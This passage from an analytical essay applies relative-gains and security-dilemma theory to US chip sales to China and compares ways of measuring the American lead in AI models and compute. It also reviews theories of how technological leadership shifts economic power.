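Joseph Grieco developed this idea in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). He was answering scholars who thought that international institutions could help states cooperate, largely by making it harder to cheat. Grieco replied that a state may refuse even a deal that nobody will cheat on if its partner would gain more. He called states "defensive positionalists", meaning that they mainly want to stop others from improving their relative position, and he proposed a formula for how much a state values an outcome:

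U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own gain, W is the rival's gain, and k is how sensitive the state is to the gap between the two gains. At k = 0, the state cares only about its own gain. At k = 1, each unit by which the rival's gain exceeds the state's cancels one unit of the state's own gain. A gap in the state's favour raises U. If both sides gain equally, k makes no difference.

Suppose that selling chips brings the seller 10 and the buyer 30:

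| Choice | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Value to seller at k = 0 | At k = 0.4 | At k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell | 10 | 30 | 10 | 2 | −2 |
| Refuse, and the buyer has no other supplier | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse, and the buyer gets 20 from another supplier | 0 | 20 | 0 | −8 | −12 |

If the buyer has no other supplier, a seller with k = 0.6 refuses to sell, giving up a profit of 10 to deny the buyer a gain of 30. A seller with k below 0.5 makes the sale. If the buyer could gain 20 by buying elsewhere, selling is better by 10 at every k, because the buyer ends up 20 ahead of the seller either way and the seller earns 10 by selling.

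The price matters too. If the seller charges one unit more, the gains become 11 and 29, and the sale is worth 0.2 to the seller at k = 0.6, just enough to go ahead. The political scientist Steven Miller, in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), argues that all gains are relative because states bargain over things they can divide, so a better share for one means a worse share for the other. That is true of bargaining over the price, but the sale also creates 40 units that wouldn't otherwise exist, and a state with a low k would be foolish to ignore them.

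Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, criticised Grieco for leaving out the status quo, meaning what a state can expect without a deal. A state facing destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more. Similarly, whether a buyer accepts a deal depends partly on whether it has another supplier.

Lieshout also noticed that Grieco's formula allows more cooperation than his prose does. Grieco wrote that a state will decline or limit cooperation if it expects its partner to gain more. But if the state gains 25, its partner gains 60, and k is 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, which is positive, so the state cooperates. Lieshout took this as a flaw in the formula, but the flaw could equally be in the prose, since governments often sign lopsided agreements.

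### What people disagree about when they argue over chips

If A is what the buyer would gain without the sale, selling beats refusing when

V > k(W − V − A)

The part in brackets is how much the sale widens the gap compared with refusing. In the example, with k = 0.6, an alternative worth 4 to the buyer is enough to make the sale the better choice.

Disputes over chip sales are mostly about these four quantities. The Trump administration argued that the H200 sale would pay well at little risk to the American lead, which implies a high V and a low W. Jensen Huang of Nvidia has argued that Chinese firms will turn to Huawei if they can't buy from Nvidia, which implies that A is high. Opponents answer that Chinese factories can't make enough good chips, so A is low and W is high. The gap in chip quality that Kahl described supports the opponents, though a buyer can make up for weaker chips by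 using more of them if it can get enough.

Trump said that the government would take 25 per cent of the H200 revenue. This raises V only if Chinese customers pay more. If Nvidia pays the share out of its existing price, the money only moves from an American company to the American government.

Two people could therefore agree about how dangerous a Chinese lead would be and still disagree about a sale, because one thinks China has good alternatives and the other doesn't. Someone's position on the sale doesn't show whether their k is high or low.

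The quantities are hard to measure. V is mostly money, while W is computing power that could serve a drug company or an air force, and there is no agreed way to convert one into the other. A also changes over time. Refusing to sell gives Chinese chipmakers guaranteed customers, so a refusal that works this year may improve what the buyer can get at home in five years. Grieco's formula leaves out this effect because it covers only a single decision.

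### What changes when there are more than two states

In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Snidal (1991) accepted that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two states, but argued that it matters much less when there are many. A state that trades may lose ground to its partner, but both gain ground on the states that stayed out.

A simplified version of the chip sale shows why. Suppose the seller compares its own gain with the average gain of all its rivals, and k is still 0.6. If the buyer is the only rival, the sale is worth −2. With one other rival that gains nothing, the average falls to 15 and the sale is worth 7. With three such rivals, the average is 7.5, which is less than the seller's own gain, and the sale is worth 11.5. Refusing also becomes riskier, because two other states may make the deal and leave the seller behind both.

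This calculation gives every rival the same weight, which is unrealistic for the United States in AI. American and Chinese firms control most of the world's compute, and American officials treat China as the rival that matters. If Washington puts nearly all the weight on China, adding other countries hardly changes the result. Snidal's objection is therefore weak for American chip sales to China. It is much stronger for American sales to Japan or the Gulf states, which can leave both buyer and seller better placed against China, and for the many countries that have no single main rival in AI.

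AI could make the world more or less like the many-state world Snidal describes. If the cost of training frontier models keeps rising, fewer countries will be able to compete. If open-weight models stay only months behind the frontier, many countries will share in the gains and it will be harder for any one of them to get far ahead.

Adding more states doesn't always make cooperation easier, though. CORDIS's *The absolute-relative-gains debate and the possibility of cooperation in varying situations*, a summary of an EU research project, disputes that Snidal's result extends to public goods, which benefit people whether or not they helped to provide them. States that pay for a public good can't get ahead of outsiders who enjoy it for free. A published method for making AI models safer is a public good.

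*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) draws on the economist Thomas Schelling to explain why restraint can also get harder as a group grows. If abandoning restraint brings a fixed private benefit and the harm falls on everyone, each member of a larger group bears a smaller share of the harm it causes. A larger number of AI powers might therefore make chip sales less contentious but joint limits on AI more contentious.

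### When a gap can become a threat

Robert Powell's deeper objection was that international relations scholars who disagreed about cooperation had started from different assumptions about what states want. Economists, by contrast, assume that firms want profit whether they are monopolists or face many competitors, and explain differences in behaviour by differences in the market. As Miller explains in his account of Powell's work, the scholars' approach turned a question about what states do into a dispute over assumptions, which evidence can't settle.

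Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, models states whose goals stay fixed while their constraints change. Each state cares only about its own gains, but one that has pulled ahead can use force against one that has fallen behind. If the losses from fighting are low enough, states avoid deals that would put them behind, and cooperation collapses. The same states cooperate again when those losses are too high for anyone to exploit a lead.

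Suppose the seller in the chip sale cares only about its own welfare, but each unit by which the buyer gets ahead adds one percentage point to the chance that the buyer will later take something worth 60 from it by force. The sale puts the buyer 20 ahead, which raises that chance by 20 percentage points and creates an expected loss of 12. The sale is then worth 10 − 12 = −2 to the seller, the same as with k = 0.6. Here k is the extra risk from each unit of the gap multiplied by what the seller would lose. If the buyer could never profit from using force, k would be zero.

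The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so either side could lose far more in a war than it could win. By Powell's reasoning, they should not worry much about who gains more from trade. AI would change this if it reduced the losses a country could expect from using force. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes how a country that alone had AI better than humans at most or all cognitive tasks might design new weapons, launch devastating cyberattacks or run very effective influence operations. Some people think it could even escape nuclear deterrence. Patell and Guest are doubtful, because reducing the expected damage from retaliation to a level the country could accept would depend on many demanding technical conditions.

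Most AI products don't come close to meeting Powell's condition. A better translation app, for example, doesn't make it easier to attack anyone. A government following his logic would worry about relative gains in systems that find weaknesses in enemy networks, but hardly at all about gains in medical imaging. It can't separate the two as easily when it sells chips, because the buyer can use the same chips for both.

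A state can also exploit a gap without fighting, for instance by threatening to cut off models or chips that another country depends on. Powell's model is about armed force, but the same reasoning applies to this kind of coercion. Nuclear weapons give less protection against it, since hardly anyone would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over lost access to models or chips.

### What raises and lowers k

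Grieco expected k to be above zero even between allies, because a state can't be sure that an ally will stay one. He thought k would be higher when the partner is a long-standing adversary, when the issue concerns security, when the state's relative power is declining, and when the gains can easily be turned into power in other areas. American officials have reason to see all four conditions in the rivalry with China over AI. The American lead in models has shrunk, and AI, as a general-purpose technology, is useful in almost every other area.

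Lieshout adds that states care less about who gains more when their capabilities are very unequal. The United States can let Vietnam gain more from a trade deal without worrying much about its own security, but China is close enough in capability for such gains to matter.

Grieco's conditions don't include regime type, but it comes up constantly in the American debate, as in Amodei's remark about DeepSeek. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. American officials treat this monopoly as an asset but would be alarmed if the company were Chinese. The Netherlands is both an ally and a democracy, so the case doesn't show which matters more. Japan was also a democratic ally in 1986, when Washington negotiated limits on its machine tool exports. A shared form of government probably lowers k without bringing it to zero.

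How much a state worries about a rival's lead also depends on how long it expects the lead to last. A rival that is six months ahead but will soon be caught has little time to turn its lead into a lasting advantage. But if good models help to build better ones, a small gap today may become a large one, and a state has reason to care about it early. Patell and Guest mention such compounding as one way the United States might get far ahead. They also note that a rival that expects to catch up needs reassurance only until it does. A short lead isn't always safer, however, because its holder may be tempted to use it before it disappears.

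### The security dilemma

States can also raise each other's k even when neither wants to harm the other, a problem Herz named the security dilemma in 1950. When one state arms and its rival arms in response, the first state takes the response as proof that it was right to worry. A policy of staying ahead can therefore create the evidence that seems to justify it. For example, any success China's chip industry has under American controls gives Washington a reason to tighten them.

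Jervis (1978) used game theory to work out when the dilemma is severe. Suppose two states each choose whether to build up their power or hold back:

| Outcome | Own gain | Rival's gain | Value at k = 0 | Value at k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Only this state builds up | 3 | 0 | 3 | 4.8 |
| Both build up | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Only the rival builds up | 0 | 3 | 0 | −1.8 |

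At k = 0, a state that expects its rival to hold back will do so too, because mutual restraint is worth 4 to it and building up alone is worth 3. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, and trust is enough to solve it. At k = 0.6, building up alone is worth 4.8, so each state builds up whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up with 2 instead of 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust no longer helps. The game changes once k passes one third, so even a moderate concern for relative gains can turn a problem of trust into one that needs enforcement, which is part of what Snidal conceded about the two-state case.

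Jervis thought the security dilemma eases when defence has the advantage over attack, and when other states can tell a defensive posture from an offensive one. It is worst when attack has the advantage and states can't tell the two postures apart. A data centre, unlike a fortress, doesn't look defensive or offensive, and the same model can find a software flaw for engineers to repair or for spies to exploit. It is less clear whether AI favours attack or defence, and the answer may differ between, for example, cyber operations and air defence.

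States also mistake the work of private companies for the work of governments. After AlphaGo, a program from the British company DeepMind, beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. Patell and Guest cite this to show that rivals may attribute a private company's work to a government. DeepMind belonged to Google's parent company, so the link to the United States was real, but AlphaGo was hardly a US government project. If Chinese planners count every release from an American company as a government advance, their k will rise even if Washington does nothing.

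The leading state also has difficulty reassuring the others. Patell and Guest consider how the United States could promise not to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. It may have less reason to keep that promise once it is far stronger, and a later president may not share the intentions of the one who made it. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States gained from it.

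They still think the effort could be worthwhile, because a rival doesn't need to be certain of American goodwill. It may already doubt that overwhelming AI superiority is possible, that the United States will get it, or that Washington would use it so aggressively. A modest increase in confidence could be enough to keep it from attacking first. There is a precedent in the Cold War, when the United States at times designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the best chance of winning a war.

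All of this assumes that both sides would settle for being safe. If one of them wants to dominate, the other's fear is justified, and holding back would only help the aggressor. A build-up looks much the same either way, so we can't conclude that China and the United States are caught in a misunderstanding just because each responds to the other.

### When being ahead is only a means

A state with a high k will give up wealth to stay ahead, but it can do so without valuing leadership for its own sake. The seller in the Powell example cared only about its own welfare, yet it refused a profitable deal. Its k of 0.6 came entirely from the risk that the buyer would use force. A state that turns down money to keep a rival behind may therefore have the same interests as before but think the world has become more dangerous.

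If a state wants a lead only for safety, k should fall when the threat falls or the lead becomes secure, and it should be low for gaps that nobody could exploit. Grieco's formula gives a state the same reward for every extra unit of lead, however far ahead it already is. Lieshout assumes instead that the more of something a state has, the less it wants another unit, which helps to explain why states don't pursue the means of security without limit. A government that wanted to be ahead for its own sake would have no reason to ease off just because it was safer.

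On this test, Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead is only weak evidence against a purely instrumental reading, because an official who doesn't know how large a lead would keep the country safe could choose the same aim out of caution.

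## Technological advantage: leads in models and computing power

A country has a technological lead when its firms or agencies can do something with a technology that a rival can't yet do, or can do only at much greater cost. Leads in AI are commonly measured in three ways. The calendar lag is the time a follower takes to match the leader's result. The index gap is the difference between two models' scores on the same tests. The compute ratio compares how much computing power each side has.

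In early December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best American model, while American firms had roughly seven times as much compute as Chinese firms. The American lead therefore looks much safer when measured by compute than by the gap between models.

### Three months behind, or eight

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates the calendar lag for 3 December 2026. Raschka takes an open-weight model's score on the Progress Index, a scale that the testing firm Artificial Analysis built for comparing models over time, and finds the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model, one whose owner keeps the weights private, scored at least as high. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Anthropic had since released Claude Fable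 5.2, which scored 368.

The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It then grew daily because nobody released a better open-weight model. A figure from launch day therefore makes the follower look closer than it usually is. The lag also depends on what counts as a release. Moonshot had been selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro since 23 October, so the lag at launch was 52 days if measured for Chinese developers rather than for downloadable models. Raschka also notes that labs may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case the public record could misstate the lead in either direction.

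Other estimates of the lag are longer. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, finds that the best open-weight models have lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months since January 2026. NDTV reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

The longest recent estimate of the gap comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's testing body. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the leading American models, though still the most capable Chinese model it had assessed, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The British study covered the same model. CAISI belongs to a government that wants American AI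 to be ahead, which could bias its estimate, but the two estimates are close enough that different tests could easily explain the difference.

### How one model fell nine points in four days

When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on its Intelligence Index. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58. Four days later, Artificial Analysis replaced several of the index's tests. Opus 5.5 still scored 58, but Kimi dropped to 46, so the gap widened from 3 points to 12 although neither model had changed.

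Artificial Analysis (2026) says that 60 per cent of the new index rests on tests with private questions or answers. Developers can train a model, deliberately or not, on tasks that resemble a public test, and sometimes on the questions themselves. They can't easily do that with a private test. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier post on the forum LessWrong that analysed 17 benchmarks, found open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. The new index therefore seems fairer, but it also contains different tasks, including agentic scientific research, so secrecy probably isn't the whole reason for Kimi's fall.

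The gap varied a lot from test to test in October:

| Test | Task | Best American model | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Diamond | Hard reasoning and knowledge questions | 68% | 37% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research at a command line | 63% | 34% |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics | 72% | 45% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Code changes good enough for a project to accept | 46% | 28% |

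All the open-weight scores in the table belong to Chinese models. Kimi K3.1 Pro came first in the world on another of the nine tests, Terminal-Bench 4.0, with 67 per cent. The 12-point gap averages this Chinese lead with American leads on most of the other tests. The gap has since grown. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 in November, which is 19 points above Kimi's October score.

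These scores also depend on how much computing a tester pays for. Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which cost about ten times as much per task. That 23-point spread is nearly twice the October gap between Opus and Kimi. Fable 5.2 scored 65, but took 44 minutes and $26.54 per task. A country short of chips could have an equally good model and still be unable to run it at that level for many people, so the gap in index scores already reflects some of the difference in computing power between countries.

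The measures conflicted most publicly over Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July. The evidence in Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) included K3's win over Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models in tests of front-end coding (building web pages). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that China had caught up at the frontier, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. K3's results on Moonshot's own published benchmarks were more modest. By the count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 and Claude Fable 5 on 12.

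The British and American governments' AI institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3 on hacking and found it "significantly below" the newest frontier models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the overall scores as 32.2 per cent for K3 and an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models. CAISI had previously found that an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, did worse on cyber and software engineering tasks than American models that were already old.

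These results are consistent, because a model can be excellent at building web pages and poor at breaking into computers. A security official has good reason to care more about the second skill. Kimi K3.1 Pro is harder to compare because Moonshot deliberately limited its ability to carry out cyberattacks, as China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reports. A low hacking score can now reflect the developer's choice, and someone who downloads the weights may be able to remove the limits with further training.

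### Anthropic's case that the lead comes from chips

The ratio of seven to one comes from Kahl's estimate of each country's share of the world's AI compute. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May with two scenarios for 2028, gives figures that show wider gaps. It says that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, and that the United States would have roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions.

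Both figures come from outside Anthropic. The Huawei numbers match those that Chris McGuire, a former White House technology official, published at the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, based on the two companies' plans for future chips. They amount to ratios of 25 to 1 and then 50 to 1, but they compare only the yearly output of two companies. They leave out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, which would make the American lead larger, and the Nvidia chips that Chinese firms use, which would make it smaller. Anthropic attributes the 11-fold figure to "one study" without saying who wrote it or when. That figure is a forecast that depends on a policy, and it is only about 50% larger than the ratio Kahl thinks already exists.

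Anthropic describes the competition as having four fronts: the most capable models ("intelligence"), adoption at home, distribution of AI abroad, and political stability through economic upheaval ("resilience"). It ranks intelligence first because it expects better models to drive adoption and exports, but it concedes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster. Like Kahl, it rejects the idea that the competition has a finish line.

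For more than a decade, most of the improvement in AI models has come from using more compute, and serving customers takes compute as well. China has talented researchers, plenty of data and cheap energy, but in Anthropic's view these are of little use without enough chips. Anthropic also argues that better algorithms can't make up for a shortage of chips, because researchers find them by running experiments, which need chips too. So "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage", and the effect should get stronger as AI does more of the research.

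Anthropic says Chinese labs have nevertheless stayed close through two workarounds. They smuggle in American chips or rent them in foreign data centres, and they train their models on the outputs of American ones. If Washington blocks both, Anthropic thinks the United States might "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months. A breakthrough that American labs released in 2028 would then reach China only in 2029 or 2030. In the second scenario, Washington does nothing and Chinese models stay a few months behind.

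Anthropic would profit from the policies it recommends. It charges $8 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2, while Moonshot charges $2 and $10 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Fewer chips for Moonshot, a ban on copying Claude's outputs and government help for American AI exports would all protect Anthropic's expensive closed model against Moonshot's cheaper open one. The parts of Anthropic's argument that no outside study supports therefore need the most checking. These include its figure of 12 to 24 months, which it says "may be possible" without showing a calculation.

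Anthropic also cites executives at Chinese labs, who say that a shortage of chips is holding them back, though they have a reason to say this because they want to buy American chips. In May, Anthropic thought Chinese labs were moving away from open releases, but Moonshot then published the weights of K3 in July and K3.1 Pro in November.

### How followers catch up

A leader gives away some of what it discovers. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, and developers everywhere built on it. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the training methods for its R1 model, and American labs learned from them.

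Training also gets cheaper. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. With that figure it's possible to turn a compute ratio into a rough calendar lag. If the follower has 1/R of the leader's compute, and the compute needed to match a given model halves every h months, the follower catches up with that model after

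t = h × log₂R

months. At h = 8, a ratio of 7 gives a lag of 22 months and a ratio of 11 gives 28. If the follower's own supply of compute also doubles every eight months, both lags halve, to 11 and 14 months. This is crude, since it assumes that each side puts everything into one model and that the follower learns every new trick at once. Still, it shows that 12 to 24 months is a reasonable guess at what the chips alone would produce. Actual estimates for 2026 run from two months to eight. Part of the difference must be that American firms split their chips among several competing labs and many paying customers, so no single American model gets the benefit of the full ratio. The rest has to come from other ways of catching up.

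Distillation is the method American labs complain about most. A developer sends a stronger model a huge number of questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This is cheap because the stronger model's owner has already paid for the hard part, getting a model to find good answers at all. Anthropic says that Chinese labs have done this through thousands of fraudulent accounts. It also says that distillation still takes a fair amount of compute, so a chip shortage would limit distillation too. According to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026), Reuters reported in November that Moonshot had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI and Anthropic were shutting it out.

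How much of China's progress depends on distillation is disputed. American labs strengthened their defences against it in the summer of 2026, and for the next two months Chinese developers released only lighter models. Many people took this as proof of dependence. The commentator 佘宗明 (She Zongming, 2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, replied that Kimi K3.1 Pro then came out despite those defences, and that Moonshot credits K3's gains to its own changes in architecture. This counts against the view that Chinese labs can only copy, but it doesn't show that Moonshot did without distillation, and the Reuters report suggests that it didn't want to.

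Open-weight models limit how far a country with enough hardware can fall behind, because it can download the best one and start from there. Even a government that refuses to run Chinese software could use Amazon's Ergo, which Raschka puts 177 days behind the frontier.

Know-how also moves with people. Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, hired Yao Shunyu from OpenAI in 2025. Some know-how is stolen. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with taking files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese firms. The theft of a frontier model's weights would be far more serious than either case, because the thief would get the whole model at once and need only chips to run it.

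### Do leads fade or compound?

Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that governments are giving up safety rules for a lead they can't keep. His main evidence is that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in thirteen months. He reasons that it makes no sense for a country to give up protections it would want permanently for an advantage that disappears within months.

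The figures come from Stanford University's AI Index, which took them from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. This is a weak measure of a technological lead. Visitors mostly ask questions that many models can answer, and the site's scale has no true zero, so a gap of "2 per cent" has no clear meaning. The gap did narrow, though. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, compared models on a scale where the best result of each period counts as 100. The leading open model of 2023, Meta's Llama 2, scored 39.9 against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. In December 2024 DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 against 95.5 for GPT-4o.

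Anthropic's theory predicts that the gap should have started to widen again as American firms bought more chips. Raschka's figures for the days on which developers published their weights don't show that:

| Weights published | Model | Country | Days behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | United States | 71 |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | China | 130 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | China | 95 |
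| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 64 |
| December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | United States | 175 |

Chinese models' lag at launch halved between DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. In remarks quoted by 4o4-ai, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, called it "surprising" that the best closed models hadn't pulled away, given their advantage in compute. He expects closed labs to gain ground where they can train directly on their users' feedback. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, he treats the long-run outcome as depending more on economics than on ability, since revenue pays for the next round of investment.

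Three launch days are weak evidence of a trend, and Chinese labs looked much worse between them. In late October, before Moonshot published its weights, the best downloadable models scored 26 points below the leader on the new Intelligence Index, and lower than even Claude Haiku 5.5. The LessWrong analysis, which used a wider set of tests than Raschka did, found that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1.

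The lag has not gone to zero either. Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, measured the same kind of gap and forecast that a frontier-level open model would come out on 3 December 2026 (Dborin, in *Prediction*), the same day for which Raschka found a lag of 93 days. Abiri is right that no American model stays unmatched for long, but American labs as a group have stayed ahead for the whole period, which one would not expect from his argument.

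Anthropic can answer that the lead would have grown if Chinese labs had not found ways around the controls. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives this some support. It summarises a report by The Information that Nvidia chips in foreign data centres were decisive for the development of Kimi K3. But this answer protects the theory from almost any result, because a long lag would be taken as evidence that chips matter and a short one as evidence that Chinese labs had evaded the controls.

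A better test began in November 2026, when Washington moved to restrict the renting of American chips abroad while the labs were blocking distillation. Insiders say that Moonshot's next big model, Kimi K4, could slip to mid-2027 if the company loses all its foreign compute. K3.1 Pro can't settle the matter, because Moonshot built K3 while it could still rent those chips, and K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, as Franzen (2026) explains in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. If nobody releases a better open-weight model before July 2027, the lag will reach ten months, and Anthropic's account will look much stronger. If K4 or a rival arrives on time and close to the frontier, a lead of 12 to 24 months will be hard to believe.

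### What a few months are worth

Anthropic's example of an early advantage is Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave to selected partners in April 2026. Mythos could find flaws in software and combine them into attacks without human help. With access to it, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. A government that has such a model three months before its rival can repair its own systems first and can also break into the rival's. Some of the benefit remains after the rival catches up, because the government keeps its repairs and any secrets it has stolen.

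Security fixes can also help the follower. In a report listed under Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model well below the frontier, produced working attacks on six Firefox releases from fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. An attacker who can read the leader's fixes doesn't need a model good enough to find the flaws, so the head start protects only those who install updates quickly.

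A lead can also ease the pressure to cut corners on safety. A lab that is three months ahead can spend up to three months on extra testing before a rival catches up. Abiri proposes that governments require such testing regardless of a lab's lead.

A three-month lead is too short for most other things a state might want to do with it. Threatening to withhold a model has little effect on a country that can download one as good in three months. Retraining an army or re-equipping an industry takes years, and by then both sides will have much better models than the one that gave the leader its head start. With the 24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for, a government could finish some of that work before its rival had a comparable model.

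## Economic advantage: growth, adoption and market share

A country's economic gains from AI may depend more on how its companies use the models they already have than on who currently has the best model. "Economic advantage" can mean faster growth for the whole country, higher profits for its leading firms, or a larger share of world markets, and a rival's success doesn't affect all three in the same way.

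Of growth, adoption and market share, only market share must fall when rivals do better, because shares always add up to 100 per cent. Even so, firms can lose share and still sell more. If American firms' share of a market fell from 80 to 60 per cent while the market tripled, their sales would more than double.

When a Chinese lab sells a model similar to an American one for less, American labs' profits usually fall because they must cut prices or lose customers. But the businesses that buy the cheaper model gain, and some of them are American. The search company Perplexity, for example, lets its subscribers use Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI.

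A rival's growth does not directly reduce a country's own growth, and may add to it through trade and cheaper tools. For example, a free Chinese model could raise American growth while cutting American labs' profits and market share. Governments worry about a rival's growth because of relative gains. If China grows faster, it can afford more ships and chips relative to the United States.

### Two theories of how technology shifts power

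Modelski and Thompson (1996), in *Leading Sectors and World Powers*, linked the rise and fall of great powers to the industries they led. Thompson (2012), in *Energy, K-Waves, Lead Economies, and Their Interpretation/Implications*, proposes a mechanism for this link. Long-term growth comes in bursts, because each cluster of radical inventions creates industries that grow quickly and then level off. One country introduces each cluster and earns monopoly profits until others learn to do the same. The profits help pay for a navy, and later for air and space power, which the country uses to lead the world's trading system. Portugal did this with African gold and Indian pepper, Britain with cotton, iron and railways, and the United States with steel, cars and aircraft.

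If AI is the next leading sector, the country whose firms dominate it should rise, and the introduction to Trump's Action Plan rests on a similar assumption. But Thompson doesn't expect any lead to last. He and Rafael Reuveny found that growth in the leader's new industries speeds up its own economy and the world's, but that world growth then slows the leader's economy as other countries catch up.

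Ding thinks the focus on new industries is a mistake. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that a general-purpose technology brings its big productivity gains only after decades, once firms in most sectors have learned to use it. In his account, the country that spreads the technology most widely through its economy rises, even if another country invented it. Spreading it depends on what he calls skill infrastructure, the education and training that produce large numbers of ordinary engineers as well as a few brilliant ones.

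Ding's historical cases follow the same pattern. Britain led the first industrial revolution because it had many mechanics and civil engineers, some of whom learned at evening lectures in mechanics' institutes, and they spread machinery across many trades. In the late nineteenth century, Germany was known for its chemists, but the United States pulled ahead in productivity by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through its factories. In the 1980s, Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics, but American companies used computers more widely, helped by a large supply of computer science graduates. He also found the same link between software education and computer use across a larger group of countries.

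The German case depends on which country counts as the leader in chemicals. Ding treats Germany as a country that dominated a leading sector and still lost. Thompson lists steel, chemicals and electronics as the leading sectors of that period and credits all three to the United States, so for him Germany isn't a counterexample. Both theories fit the rise of Britain and then the United States, so those cases alone can't show which theory is right. Japan should be the better test, because it led in industries that many people expected to decide the future and still didn't overtake the United States.

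### Objections to the diffusion theory

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) collects reviews that question both the Japanese case and the theory's usefulness, along with a reply from Ding. David Kang thinks Japan simply had too few people to overtake the United States. China has four times the American population, so its economy would match America's in size with only a quarter of the output per head.

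Ding answers that power depends on efficiency as well as size, and that Japan came close on both, with output per head peaking at about 85 per cent of the American level and total output at 71 per cent. But the 71 per cent reflects an unusually strong yen. Japan had about half of America's population, so with 85 per cent of its output per head, Japan's economy would have been a little over 40 per cent as large. Kang therefore has a point that Japan would probably have stayed behind in total output anyway, though a failure to spread computers may explain why its productivity stalled.

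Daniel Drezner objects that nobody can tell in advance which technologies will become general-purpose, and that politicians won't plan for gains that are decades away. Ding points to methods for spotting such technologies early, such as counting how many classes of patent use a technology's vocabulary. The difficulty of prediction now matters much less for AI, because hardly anyone doubts that it has uses across the economy.

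Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raise the more serious problem that Ding doesn't specify beforehand which institutions spread a technology well. The institutions were evening lectures in one century and computer science degrees in another. If we can identify the right ones only after seeing who won, no outcome could count against the theory. Ding accepts that their form varies but says they all serve to widen the pool of engineers, and that can at least be measured before the outcome is known.

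Wei and Solingen also ask whether AI is different because it replaces workers. If AI agents can install and maintain other AI systems, a country may need fewer engineers to spread the technology, and broad training would matter less than it did for steam or electricity.

### What a head start is worth

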